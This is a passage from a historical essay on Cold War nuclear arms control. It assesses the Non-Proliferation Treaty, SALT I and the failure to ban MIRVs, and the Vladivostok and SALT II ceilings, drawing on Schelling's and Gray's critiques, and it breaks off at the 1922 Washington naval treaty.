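Kaldor turned Myrdal's idea into a broader theory in her book *The Imaginary War* (1990). She argued that deterrence kept the idea of war alive in military exercises, spy stories and nuclear scares, and that this imagined war legitimated Soviet domination of Central Europe, American leadership of Western Europe and the arms race itself. Her theory differs from the charge that treaties legitimated arms buildups, because if hostility between the superpowers legitimated their weapons, agreements that reduced the hostility should have weakened the case for those weapons. Kaldor credits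 the eventual challenge to the Cold War to peace movements and human rights groups that campaigned together across the East-West divide.

The Norwegian scholar Kjølv Egeland has since criticized the idea of a "nuclear order". He argues that the phrase makes an unequal distribution of weapons sound stable and legitimate, while disarmament always remains in the future. The Wilson Center essay presents Myrdal as an early critic of this order. It concludes that the nuclear states ignored their duties under Article VI, though it judges the treaty fairly successful at preventing the spread of weapons.

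### Did the treaty limit the number of nuclear states?

Kennedy had feared at least 15 nuclear states by the 1970s. The American theorist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, counted seven, including India and Israel. There are nine today. But comparing these counts with Kennedy's forecast overstates the treaty's effect, because the forecast was probably too high even without a treaty. Waltz thought nuclear weapons had always spread slowly and would keep doing so.

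Thee's essay offers a better test because he named the countries that worried him. Six had refused to sign: Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Another six had signed but not ratified: West Germany, Japan, Egypt, Turkey, Libya and South Korea. He found it hard to see how the treaty could hold them back. All six in the second group ratified by 1981, although Libya worked secretly on a bomb until 2003. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil joined later that decade. Of the twelve, only India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, now have nuclear weapons. North Korea, the ninth nuclear state, joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

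This record does not prove that the treaty stopped anyone, because countries that wanted a bomb had a reason not to join. American protection and pressure probably did much to keep West Germany, Japan and South Korea from building one. Even so, the cost of building a bomb had become a weak restraint by 1975, when SIPRI published a study by Myrdal of the treaty's political problems. SIPRI considered the treaty the main political barrier to the spread of weapons for many states. It gave governments reason to expect their neighbours to hold back too, and it provided inspectors who could check. There would probably be more nuclear states without it, though nobody can say how many.

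If so, joint management also had a benefit that non-nuclear states shared. Some of Myrdal's own evidence supports this. She noted that American officials justified a small missile defence by citing the threat from China, the newest nuclear power. Each additional nuclear state would have given the superpowers another such argument, so a treaty that kept the number down may also have slightly restrained their buildup.

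The evidence that the treaty legitimized that buildup is weaker. It set no ceiling that planners could treat as a target, and the superpowers did not need it to justify new weapons to their legislatures. It did give five arsenals a recognized legal status, and the combined American and Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s despite Article VI. But the article also gave other states a basis for complaint. When members agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely, they also called for a ban on all nuclear tests by the end of 1996, and negotiators produced one that year.

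Myrdal's forecast of the political damage was more accurate than her fear that the disarmament pledge would be ineffective. In 1967 she predicted "a sense of malaise" between the superpowers and smaller states if nothing balanced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fifty years later, non-nuclear states that had lost patience with Article VI negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Kaldor counts 95 signatories, and none of the nine nuclear states has joined.

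## SALT I and the multiple-warhead missile

In July 1968, the month the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States and the Soviet Union would begin talks on limiting long-range missiles and missile defences. Limiting these weapons was one of the four measures on Myrdal's list. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August kept the talks from starting, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969, under President Nixon. In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, together known as SALT I. SALT I is the standard example of diversion because it froze the number of missile launchers but let both governments put more warheads on each missile.

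The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, one of the two SALT I agreements, deserves credit for preventing a race in missile defences. An American official interviewed by the broadcaster WGBH recalled an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would have 12,000 defence sites by 1975, but under the treaty it had 100.

### What the Interim Agreement froze

The other agreement, on offensive missiles, was to last five years while the two sides negotiated a permanent one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, it barred both sides from building new silos for intercontinental missiles and capped each side's submarine launch tubes. It did not cover bombers or limit warheads.

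| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine launch tubes | 656 | 740 |
| **Total launchers** | **1,710** | **2,347** |
| Warheads | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |
| **Warheads per launcher** | **3.5** | **1.6** |

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) gives these launcher and warhead figures, though the Arms Control Association counts 1,618 Soviet silos. The United States could have up to 710 submarine tubes and the Soviet Union up to 950, but only by scrapping an older launcher for each tube added.

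The warhead figures come from a letter of June 1972 in which Alexander Haig, deputy to Nixon's national security adviser Henry Kissinger, tried to reassure Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. Reagan could see that the Soviets had 37% more launchers, and Haig answered that the Americans had about 60% more warheads. His figure of 3,700 Soviet warheads is doubtful, because the Soviet Union deployed no MIRVs until 1974 and its 2,347 missiles could not have carried that many separately aimed warheads. He may have included bomber weapons, or clusters of warheads that all fall on one target. A year later, Senator Edward Kennedy gave figures of 5,900 American and 2,200 Soviet warheads, which imply an even larger American lead.

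### "Stop Where We Are"

Johnson had authorized the American MIRV programme in January 1965. The military wanted MIRVs partly because a missile that releases several warheads can overwhelm a missile defence, and the Soviet Union soon began to build one around Moscow. MIRVs were also a cheap way to add firepower after the United States stopped building launchers. The first test flight was in August 1968. By June 1969 the military had tested land-based missiles with MIRVs seven times and planned 21 more tests over the next year.

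A ban on multiple-warhead missiles would have to come before the tests were finished. Satellites and radar could detect a missile releasing several warheads in flight, but once a country had perfected the technique, nobody could tell from outside whether a missile in its silo carried one warhead or several.

In May 1969 Gerard Smith, who headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and was about to lead the American delegation, proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing launchers, bombers, missile defences and air defences, and by ending tests of new types of missile, including MIRVs. Kissinger chaired a meeting about the proposal on 19 June. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, Smith's paper estimated that 79% of American land-based missiles would survive a Soviet first strike in 1978 under the freeze. When Morton Halperin, Schelling's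 co-author and by then a member of Kissinger's staff, asked about the alternative, Smith said 44% would survive without any agreement. Out of 1,054 missiles, that is roughly 830 survivors with the freeze and 460 without an agreement. Kissinger thought the paper so favourable to the United States that Moscow might not agree.

General Royal Allison, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that a MIRV ban would control technology, which was neither feasible nor desirable. Smith replied that the 1963 test ban had controlled technology too, and that without such controls the arms race could continue and even become more expensive. The two men also disagreed about cheating. The CIA's representative supported Smith, because under a complete freeze any new activity would look suspicious. But Laurence Lynn, one of Kissinger's aides, pointed out that if the Soviets did something ambiguous,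 the United States could not respond with a programme of its own without breaking the agreement.

Smith, the chief American negotiator, made his best-known argument at a second meeting, on 17 July, for which there are also State Department minutes. Kissinger asked why anyone should prefer a broad agreement to a narrow one. Smith answered that if you leave some weapons uncontrolled, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels" and may fool yourself into thinking you have achieved something. A narrow agreement would also recognize Moscow as an equal, and Smith wanted more in return than a freeze on launchers. Later in the meeting he remarked that some observers thought the United States was doing more nuclear testing under the 1963 treaty than before it. Stone published the same argument ten months later.

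In August, General Earle Wheeler (1969), chairman of the Joint Chiefs, set out the military's reasons for opposing Smith in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)*. He argued that a halt in American launcher construction was the fair exchange for a halt in Soviet launcher construction, and that giving up MIRV tests as well would be an extra concession. He thought the United States needed MIRVs to get through Soviet defences and to offset some 300 Soviet launchers already under construction, which Smith's proposed moratorium would allow Moscow to finish. He also doubted that the United States would detect MIRV tests if the Soviets changed the way they flew them.

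Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Laird*, rejected Smith's whole package in June but thought a moratorium on MIRV tests during the talks could be useful, because it would restrain the Soviets and keep a ban possible. By September he had turned against a ban.

Nixon had little interest in a freeze. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, he said in June that counterforce, the ability to destroy the enemy's weapons, "can be an asset". According to Kieninger, he forbade Smith to present the freeze to the Soviets and told him to explore their intentions instead. In October he told Kissinger that MIRVs were the only issue "we really want to hold the line on".

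### The inspection demand

Congress pressed Nixon on MIRVs. Edward Brooke, a Republican senator, urged him in April 1969 to propose a moratorium on MIRV tests, and 45 members of Congress warned in June that the "nuclear genie" would soon be out of the bottle. In the spring of 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for Brooke's resolution calling for an immediate halt to the deployment of strategic weapons.

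When negotiations resumed in Vienna in April 1970, the United States therefore proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs that would still allow production and would require inspectors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and required no inspectors. Each proposal suited the country that made it. The Americans had almost finished testing, so they could stop testing and keep building warheads. The Soviets had not started testing, so a ban on it would have left them permanently behind.

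Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger attached the inspection demand so that Moscow would refuse. No document he quotes states this motive, and inspection had a technical justification. Everyone at the July 1969 meeting accepted that the United States could not verify a ban on deployment by itself. But Kissinger had wondered aloud there whether a ban on testing needed inspectors, so he knew the case for inspecting a test ban was weaker. His scientific advisers, the State Department and Smith's agency all believed that American intelligence could monitor a ban adequately without inspectors. The President's General Advisory Committee on arms control agreed. Its chairman, John McCloy, who had negotiated the disarmament principles of 1961, told Nixon that the American position "almost insures a new round of arms competition". Given Nixon's private remarks about MIRVs, Kieninger is probably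 right.

American officials might not have welcomed inspectors either. McCloy recalled that when the United States pressed Moscow to accept inspection in earlier years, officials studied what they would allow at home and found themselves reluctant. Because the Soviets refused, the Americans never had to decide what to allow.

The episode supports the legitimation charge better than the final agreement does, because the offer let Nixon tell Congress that he had tried to stop MIRVs while the tests went on. The administration's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared for the Moscow summit, later blamed Soviet counterproposals for the lack of MIRV limits.

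### Would Moscow have accepted a ban?

Kieninger says nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted the offer Smith wanted, since Washington never made it. Smith had heard second-hand that Soviet officials expected a quick agreement on a MIRV test ban, although he called such reports "irresponsible chit-chat". Moscow clearly wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defences, and a ban on defences would have removed the main public argument for MIRVs. In July 1971 the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, asked about banning missile defences entirely. Smith wanted to make a formal proposal at once, but Nixon refused.

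There are also reasons to doubt that the Soviets would have agreed to limit MIRVs. In 1964, when they were behind, they rejected an American offer to freeze strategic weapons. In 1969 they were behind again, this time in MIRVs, and their delegation did not mention MIRVs during the first round of talks. Smith thought they might have been waiting for Congress to force the Americans to raise the subject. Wheeler predicted that if Moscow believed the American tests had already succeeded, it would be very suspicious of an offer to stop testing. By the summer of 1970 the tests had succeeded, and Kieninger writes that after that the Soviets would have accepted only a combined ban on testing, production and deployment.

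A compromise between the two proposals of 1970 may have been possible. In a document published by the National Security Archive, the General Advisory Committee recommended adding a ban on flight tests to the Soviet proposal, and judged that the United States could monitor it. Each side would then have given up the right that benefited it most. The Soviets might still have refused, because they would have had to stop testing before they had learned to build MIRVs, while the Americans kept the knowledge from their own tests. The best time for a ban was probably early 1969, when the United States had completed only a few tests, but Nixon spent most of that year deciding on his position.

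### Bargaining chips and promised weapons

The main bargaining chip in the talks was Safeguard, Nixon's plan to build missile defences at up to twelve sites, initially to protect silos. Many senators thought it useless or dangerous, and in August 1969 it survived only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tied vote. Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*, use Nixon's secret White House recordings to show how the talks helped him defend Safeguard. In early 1971 he told leading senators of both parties that the negotiations were making progress and that Congress should not undercut him by opposing it.

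Safeguard did win a concession as a bargaining chip. Moscow wanted to limit defences first and discuss offensive missiles later, which would have let it keep building launchers. Kissinger negotiated secretly with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without telling Smith, and that spring the Soviets agreed to freeze some offensive weapons at the same time as limiting defences. The ABM Treaty then limited each country to two defence sites. The United States completed only one, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976. Safeguard therefore does not support the critics' claim that bargaining chips outlast the negotiations that justified them.

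But the missile defences that the treaty permitted also helped to justify MIRVs, which the Interim Agreement did not limit. In July 1970 David Packard, Laird's deputy, wrote that if Moscow kept a defence around its capital, it would be "easier for us to defend our MIRV before Congress". According to Kieninger, this is why the White House and the Pentagon resisted a complete ban on defences. When Smith revived the idea of a complete ban in January 1971, Kissinger offered Dobrynin a different deal two days later, in which Moscow would keep its defences and the United States would have three sites.

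When Laird learned of Kissinger's secret deal in May 1971, he warned Nixon that the prospect of arms control would make it harder to get money from Congress for strategic weapons. In June 1972 he told Congress that his support for SALT depended on funding for new strategic weapons, including the Trident missile submarine and the B-1 bomber. The Joint Chiefs also set conditions, asking for better intelligence to check Soviet compliance, an aggressive programme of modernization, and vigorous research and development. These closely resembled the safeguards they had obtained in 1963.

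The bargain probably did not create these programmes. The Pentagon had awarded the contract for the B-1 in 1970 and had asked for money to speed up Trident in January 1972, four months before the summit. At most the bargain protected them from cuts, which still helped because Congress might otherwise have delayed them. The long-range cruise missile, a small pilotless aircraft that can carry a nuclear warhead, is a clearer case of arms control encouraging a new weapon. Laird requested money for a submarine-launched version after the signing. In 1973 Kissinger supported cruise missiles largely as something to trade in the next round of talks, but the military came to value them. Kieninger writes that by 1975 disagreement over how to count them was one of two issues that held up a new treaty. The United States began deploying them in the 1980s.

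### An agreement for advantage

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* offers a way to understand what Nixon and Kissinger were doing. Maurer adds a third purpose, advantage, to disarmament and stability. A government can seek an agreement that limits its rival more strictly than itself, or one that equally limits a weapon more useful to the rival. He does not dismiss this as cynicism, because if some states are more likely than others to start wars, an agreement that keeps their more peaceful opponents ahead may help prevent one. He also argues that governments usually combine purposes, and that people who want quite different things from an agreement can all support it.

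The Interim Agreement's freeze on launchers interrupted only the Soviet programme, because the United States was not building any. In June 1972 Kissinger told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the agreement confined the competition "to the area of technology", where the United States had "a significant advantage". He was confident that the American lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. MIRVs in silos put "a premium on striking first", which he said at the same briefing would be an extremely dangerous way for either side to seek a decisive advantage.

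Nixon cared mostly about the political benefits of SALT. A few weeks before the summit, he told Kissinger that he "couldn't care less" about SALT. Garrity and Mahan report that he often talked about how much credit Kennedy had gained from the 1963 test ban, even though he and Kissinger thought little of its strategic value. But he believed that Americans, tired of the war in Vietnam, would not pay for an all-out arms race. He could therefore see the agreement as a way to slow Soviet programmes he lacked the money and votes to match.

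The weakness of this strategy was that the Soviets could also build MIRVs. Smith's agency had warned in 1969 that by 1978 the SS-9, the heaviest Soviet missile, could carry eight warheads. Four hundred SS-9s would then carry 3,200, about three for every American silo. The Soviets began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974, then added about 500 warheads a year to their land-based force.

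By then Kissinger had changed his mind. In March 1973 he told the new chief negotiator, Alexis Johnson, that it would not help the Americans to have equally good MIRVs, because that "just makes it a first strike world again". In May he asked Brezhnev to accept a ban on testing land-based MIRVs that would have let the United States keep those it had already developed. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger admitted privately that the American position on MIRVs was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

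The US Defense Department estimated that at the start of 1980 the United States had about 9,200 strategic warheads, including bomber weapons, and the Soviet Union had about 6,000. Compared with the figures Senator Kennedy gave in 1973, the American total had grown by more than half and the Soviet total had nearly tripled. The number of missile launchers on each side stayed close to its 1972 total.

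Both countries would probably have deployed MIRVs without any agreement, so this growth does not prove that SALT I diverted the arms race into them. Johnson approved the American programme more than four years before the talks opened, and the CIA had found the first signs of a Soviet one by June 1969. Smith's warning is more accurate as a comparison between two agreements. A freeze on launchers alone allowed a race in warheads that a broader freeze might have stopped, if Moscow had accepted it.

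The case for the Interim Agreement depends on the launchers the Soviets did not build. In late 1966 American officials expected them to have at most about 550 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1968. By 1972 they had 1,607, an increase of about 260 a year. At that rate they would have added 1,300 more during the agreement's five years, and each could later have carried several warheads. The 1,300 figure is an upper limit, since Moscow may already have been close to the number it wanted.

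Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American SALT delegation and later a historian of the period, judged SALT I more favourably than Kieninger does. He regarded the ABM Treaty as a major achievement and the negotiations as a foundation for later limits, but he too considered the failure to stop MIRVs a serious missed opportunity. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* credits the agreements with slowing the arms race, whereas Kieninger writes that SALT I "spurred" it. Garthoff's view fits the evidence best. The agreements limited defences and launchers, which both sides might otherwise have built in larger numbers, but they did not limit MIRVs, which were making silos vulnerable.

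By early 1974 Kissinger thought he had "nothing left to offer the Soviets" in return for restraint on MIRVs. He privately considered giving up either the B-1 or Trident but traded neither. That November Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford, Nixon's successor, agreed on a common ceiling for missiles with MIRVs, which both countries were by then deploying.

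## The Vladivostok and SALT II ceilings

Ford and Brezhnev met at Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974 and agreed that each country could have up to 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles, counting long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers together. Up to 1,320 of these could be missiles with MIRVs. Negotiators were to write these limits into a treaty lasting until 1985.

Critics of arms control argue that governments treat such a ceiling as a target, as several navies did with the interwar warship limits. When Ford announced the Vladivostok figures on 2 December, he told reporters that the United States had "an obligation to stay up to that ceiling".

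### Where the numbers came from

In late 1972, according to the Department of Defense's official history *SALT II*, a committee chaired by Kissinger considered three common ceilings: 2,200, about what the United States had; 2,500, about what the Soviet Union had; and 1,500, which would have meant deep cuts. Kissinger thought 2,500 would be the easiest to negotiate, but he doubted that Congress would fund the buildup needed to reach it. He was already assuming that the United States would use its full allowance.

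The ceilings had to be equal because of Congress. SALT I had left the Soviet Union with more launchers, and in September 1972 both houses passed a resolution asking the president not to accept inferior levels again, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Treaty (SALT I)*. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who favoured large defence budgets, sponsored it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed with him, and their chairman, Admiral Thomas Moorer, wrote in May 1973 that equality mattered more than a low ceiling and that he would take it "even at the 2500 level".

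By October 1974 the United States planned a force of 1,976 delivery vehicles: 1,000 land-based missiles, 736 submarine-based missiles and 240 B-1 bombers. Brezhnev proposed limits of 2,400 for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. Kissinger told Ford that reaching even 2,200 would mean keeping obsolete weapons or buying new ones, which he considered expensive and unnecessary. He also thought the extra 200 Soviet launchers would bring Moscow no real advantage. He still advised Ford to insist on equal numbers, because an unequal deal would hurt him politically.

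The ceiling was therefore 424 above the American plan. Kissinger had wanted it closer to the plan. In August, he told Ford he hoped for a ceiling "beyond which we wouldn't go anyway", according to a record on Wikisource. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Council* show that he later suggested 2,000, which would have accommodated the planned force, but expected the Soviets would need to start at 2,400.

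The MIRV limit was closer to what the two sides meant to build. Moscow had asked for 1,100 missiles with MIRVs over five years and settled for 1,320 over ten. *SALT Fact Sheet*, a memorandum by two of Kissinger's aides (Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, 1974), put planned American MIRV deployments at 1,450 by 1983, so the limit appeared to cut the programme by about 9%. But 154 of those missiles were the MX, a large new missile still in development. Without them, the plan came to 1,296, just under the limit.

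Soviet generals also wanted a higher limit than they planned to use. The Americans proposed that each side put MIRVs on no more than 200 of its heaviest missiles. Kissinger reported that the Soviets said they had no plans for more, but that their generals "would not give up rights to have more". Aviation Week (1974) concluded that the agreement allowed both countries to do "pretty much what they already contemplated".

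### Defending the budget

On the morning of 2 December, Ford discussed the agreement with his advisers. The minutes, published by the National Security Council (1974), are the best evidence that officials saw the ceiling as a target. Ford said "we have to fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level". Kissinger added that if Congress refused, it would be accepting "perceived inferiority", and that "all the arguments we made before on the defense program can be made now".

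Kissinger said there was no military difference between a ceiling of 2,400 and one of 2,200, because both sides could destroy each other many times over at any level. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, asked him not to say so in public. Schlesinger said the Pentagon was trying to get its budget passed, and "if we tell them we have overkill, it won't help".

Schlesinger wanted about $95 billion for defence as a whole, and the White House budget office wanted about $93 billion. Ford proposed to discuss both the substance of the request and the "perceptions related to the agreement". Kissinger supported the higher figure, arguing that the Soviets might lose interest in signing a treaty if they believed the Americans could not afford to reach the limits.

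That evening a reporter asked Ford how many billions this permitted buildup would cost. According to the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974), Ford denied that the agreement permitted a buildup and said that it capped one. Another reporter asked whether he meant to stay below the ceiling or try to reach it. Ford said both, and promised a budget that would keep American forces "up to or aimed at that objective". The agreement set only a maximum and did not require either country to build up to it.

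The officials' arguments support the legitimation charge, but they are weaker evidence that the agreement increased spending. Ford expected the cost of strategic weapons to stay level apart from inflation. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote that the agreement required no new programmes, and the weapons Ford mentioned were again the B-1 and the Trident submarine. As in 1972, the agreement at most helped to protect these programmes from Congress.

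The Pentagon also used the lack of a treaty to argue for more spending. When the talks stalled in August 1975, Schlesinger told Ford that if they failed he would need an extra $3 billion in the next budget, including $2 billion for strategic forces. He wanted to speed up work on a new submarine missile, build B-1 bombers faster, and deploy more than the planned 550 Minuteman III missiles, the American land-based missile with MIRVs. If the Pentagon would ask for more money with or without an agreement, the agreement is not the main reason for its requests.

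Ford also claimed that the ceilings were lower than what the Soviets would otherwise have built. He told his advisers that the minimum, middle and maximum intelligence estimates were all above the limits. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, agreed, but warned that many of the projections were matters of judgment and "might be open to attack".

### The treaty of 1979

Turning the Vladivostok figures into a treaty took nearly five years. The main obstacles were a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire, which Moscow refused to count, and American cruise missiles. In 1975 the Soviet ambassador told Kissinger that his government could not accept "11,000 free warheads" on cruise missiles that no limit covered. This was the diversion problem again, raised this time by the side that was behind in cruise missiles.

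When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, he tried to replace the Vladivostok limits with much lower ones. He proposed 1,800 to 2,000 delivery vehicles and at most 550 land-based missiles with MIRVs, which was exactly the number the United States had. Brezhnev, as the State Department records, balked at discarding the agreement he had reached with Ford. The two leaders signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Its main limits fitted inside one another:

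- 2,400 delivery vehicles, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981;
- within that total, 1,320 missiles with MIRVs and bombers with long-range cruise missiles, counted together;
- within the 1,320, 1,200 missiles with MIRVs;
- within the 1,200, 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs.

The treaty also froze the number of heavy missile launchers, of which the Soviet Union had 308 and the United States none. It limited the warheads on each type of missile, with a maximum of ten for land-based missiles, and allowed each side one new type of land-based missile. For the United States that would be the MX, which Carter had approved for full development a few days before the signing.

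The Senate never voted on the treaty. Carter asked it to delay after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" while campaigning, but as president he kept to its limits, a course that Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* called strange. Moscow said it would also keep to them.

### The forces under the limits

The 1974 totals come from Lodal and Sonnenfeldt. The 1979 totals are those the two governments declared when they signed the treaty. The 1979 American total includes more than 200 bombers in storage, which the 1985 total excludes.

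| Limit | Country | 1974 | 1979 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All delivery vehicles:** 2,400, then 2,250 | US | 2,300 | 2,283 | about 1,900 |
| | USSR | 2,500 | 2,504 | about 2,500 |
| **Missiles with MIRVs, plus (from 1979) bombers with cruise missiles:** 1,320 | US | about 800 | 1,049 | about 1,300 |
| | USSR | almost none | 752 | about 1,150 |
| **Missiles with MIRVs:** 1,200 (from 1979) | US | – | 1,046 | 1,198 |
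| | USSR | – | 752 | about 1,100 |
| **Land-based missiles with MIRVs:** 820 (from 1979) | US | – | 550 | 550 |
| | USSR | – | 608 | 818 |

The MIRV limits allowed both countries to expand their forces, and both did. The Soviet Union had 608 land-based missiles with MIRVs when it signed and stopped at 818, two below the limit. This is the strongest evidence for the critics, unless the two countries had already planned to build more than the limits allowed. American plans from 1974 exceeded the MIRV limit, but only because they included the MX. Soviet plans are not known, but American estimates put them above the Vladivostok limits.

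The overall ceiling would have forced the Soviet Union to dismantle about 100 delivery vehicles under the Vladivostok agreement and 254 under SALT II. SALT II would have required the United States to remove 33, which it could have taken from its stored bombers. The treaty never entered into force, and the Soviet Union did not make these cuts. It stayed at about 2,500 delivery vehicles, retiring old launchers as it deployed new ones, and the Reagan administration accused it of slightly exceeding the 2,504 it had declared. Because the Senate did not ratify SALT II, the missing Soviet cuts count against the treaty's opponents more than against the treaty.

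The United States never reached the overall ceiling of 2,400. Although Ford had spoken of an obligation to build up to it, the American force shrank as it retired old submarines, missiles and bombers. The United States also never came close to the limit of 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs. The claim that the ceiling became a target is wrong for these two limits, apparently because the military did not plan for that many weapons and Congress did not fund them. The officials' argument in 1974 did protect the programmes they already had.

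One limit did force the United States to make a cut. In 1985 the Navy was about to send its seventh Trident submarine, with 24 missile tubes, on sea trials, which would have raised the number of American missiles with MIRVs to 1,214. Reagan thought the treaty was flawed, and the Senate had never approved it, but in June he announced that the Navy would dismantle an older working submarine, the Sam Rayburn, to stay within the treaty's limits. The Sam Rayburn had 16 tubes, so this brought the count down to 1,198.

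The Sam Rayburn was twenty years old, however, so the sacrifice was small. In May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations. He also said that the Navy would retire two more submarines of the same generation because of the cost of overhauling them, which suggests that the Sam Rayburn might not have lasted much longer anyway. That November the Air Force equipped its 131st B-52 bomber with cruise missiles, which took the United States over the limit of 1,320. The Air Force had been converting bombers for years, and staying within the limit would have required the government to retire a missile for each additional bomber it converted.

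### Schelling's complaint

By then Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control, had turned against the way governments practised it. In "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1985), he considered the ABM Treaty of 1972 "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". He described the later proposals on offensive weapons as "mostly mindless" and wrote that it often looked as if "it is the arms negotiations that are driving the arms race". Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, quotes the essay at length in a 2013 Arms Control Wonk piece of the same title.

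Schelling's explanation was that negotiators had shifted their interest "from the character of weapons to their numbers". They worried about "matching enemy capabilities whether we like them or not", even when the enemy's weapons were of a kind nobody ought to want. Schelling thought a government should want weapons that were "neither susceptible to preemption nor capable of preemption", meaning they could survive a first strike but not carry one out. He saw no convincing reason other than saving money to prefer a smaller number. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020), he wanted negotiators to consider features such as accuracy, speed of delivery, the number of warheads for each target, and whether a weapon could be recalled after launch.

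In 1985, for example, Reagan retired a submarine to meet the SALT II limit, when he could have retired 14 Minuteman III missiles in silos instead. By Schelling's standard, retiring the Minuteman missiles would have been better, because missiles with MIRVs in silos invite a first strike. But SALT II counted each missile as one, whether it was on a submarine or in a silo.

The problem was larger on the Soviet side. The 818 missiles the Soviet Union had within its limit could carry up to about 5,800 warheads, more than five for every American silo. The 308 heaviest could carry 3,080 of these, almost as many as Gerard Smith's agency had warned of in 1969.

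Schelling's criticism is less fair to SALT II than to Vladivostok. The 1979 treaty distinguished between types of weapon by setting a separate limit for land-based missiles with MIRVs and capping the warheads on each missile. But negotiators set these limits too high to protect the silos. Carter's proposed limit of 550 land-based missiles with MIRVs would have come closer to what Schelling wanted, but Brezhnev rejected it.

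Schlesinger had made a similar objection before the ceilings were agreed. He wanted to limit throw weight, the weight a missile can carry to its target, because missiles with more throw weight can deliver more or larger warheads. The heaviest Soviet missiles had about eight times the throw weight of a Minuteman III. In October 1974 Schlesinger told Ford that SALT had two aims, "arms balance and arms stability". He said equal totals would achieve balance, but stability also required limits on throw weight and on the explosive power of warheads. Ford chose equal totals, which he could defend to Congress. At his press conference he pointed out that the United States was free to increase its own throw weight, and called this flexibility one of the agreement's benefits. When a reporter asked whether that would be an arms race, Ford replied that it would be an attempt to achieve equality.

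Satellites could also check equal numbers of launchers more easily than accuracy or explosive power, so negotiators had a practical reason to count launchers. Krepon agrees with Schelling that weapons designed to destroy other weapons lead to excessive arsenals, but he defends numbers as a rough indicator of whether countries are moving in a safer or more dangerous direction.

Cameron, a historian, thinks Schelling misjudged the governments' aims. In his account, American leaders in the 1960s and 1970s used arms control mainly to prevent war by managing political disputes, such as those over Germany and the spread of nuclear weapons. They kept improving their forces to reassure allies and persuade sceptics at home that the United States could still defend its interests. This explains why the treaties left so many dangerous weapons alone. His account also supports part of the disarmers' case,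 because it treats new weapons as a condition of the agreements, as the Joint Chiefs did in 1963 and 1972.

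## Colin Gray's paradox and the interwar naval treaties

Schelling blamed the failures of arms control on negotiators who counted the wrong things. Colin Gray thought better negotiators would not have helped, because the obstacle was the hostility between the rivals. One of his main historical cases was the naval treaties that the United States and Britain signed between 1922 and 1936, the first two with Japan. The treaties support some of his points, but not the paradox as he stated it.

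### The argument of *House of Cards*

Gray (1992), in *House of Cards*, reviewed arms limitation from the 1920s to the end of the Cold War and concluded that it had never worked because it never could. The argument has five steps:

1. States arm because they have political conflicts. Weapons are a symptom of the conflict and not its source.
2. The worse the conflict, the more both states would gain from limits on their weapons.
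3. The worse the conflict, the less willing either state is to give up weapons it may need.
4. States that need limits therefore cannot get them, and states that can get them have little need of them.
5. Agreements therefore register good relations and do not produce them.

Gray had been working towards this argument for years. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) traced the Soviet-American rivalry to geopolitical and ideological antagonism, and judged that the SALT agreements had simply recorded the existing balance. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, came to a similar view. Payne quotes him as saying that political relations affected the success or failure of arms control much more than arms control affected political relations.

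Gray's 1982 essay also gives a reason to doubt step 1. He wrote that individual Soviet weapons programmes owed a great deal to inertia and bureaucratic politics. If he was right, a state may be building some weapons that its political conflict does not require, and it could trade those away without first settling the conflict.

Gray was also less sweeping in places than his book's title suggests. In *An Approach to Naval Arms Control*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Gray (1989) called arms control "modestly unhelpful" and thought agreements were unlikely to do much for peace or to put a country in serious danger. He admitted that nobody can know which wars or accidents an agreement prevented.

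### The Washington treaty of 1922

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). In 1916 Congress had authorized a programme that would have given the United States a fleet to match Britain's. Japan planned eight new battleships and eight battle cruisers, and was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy.

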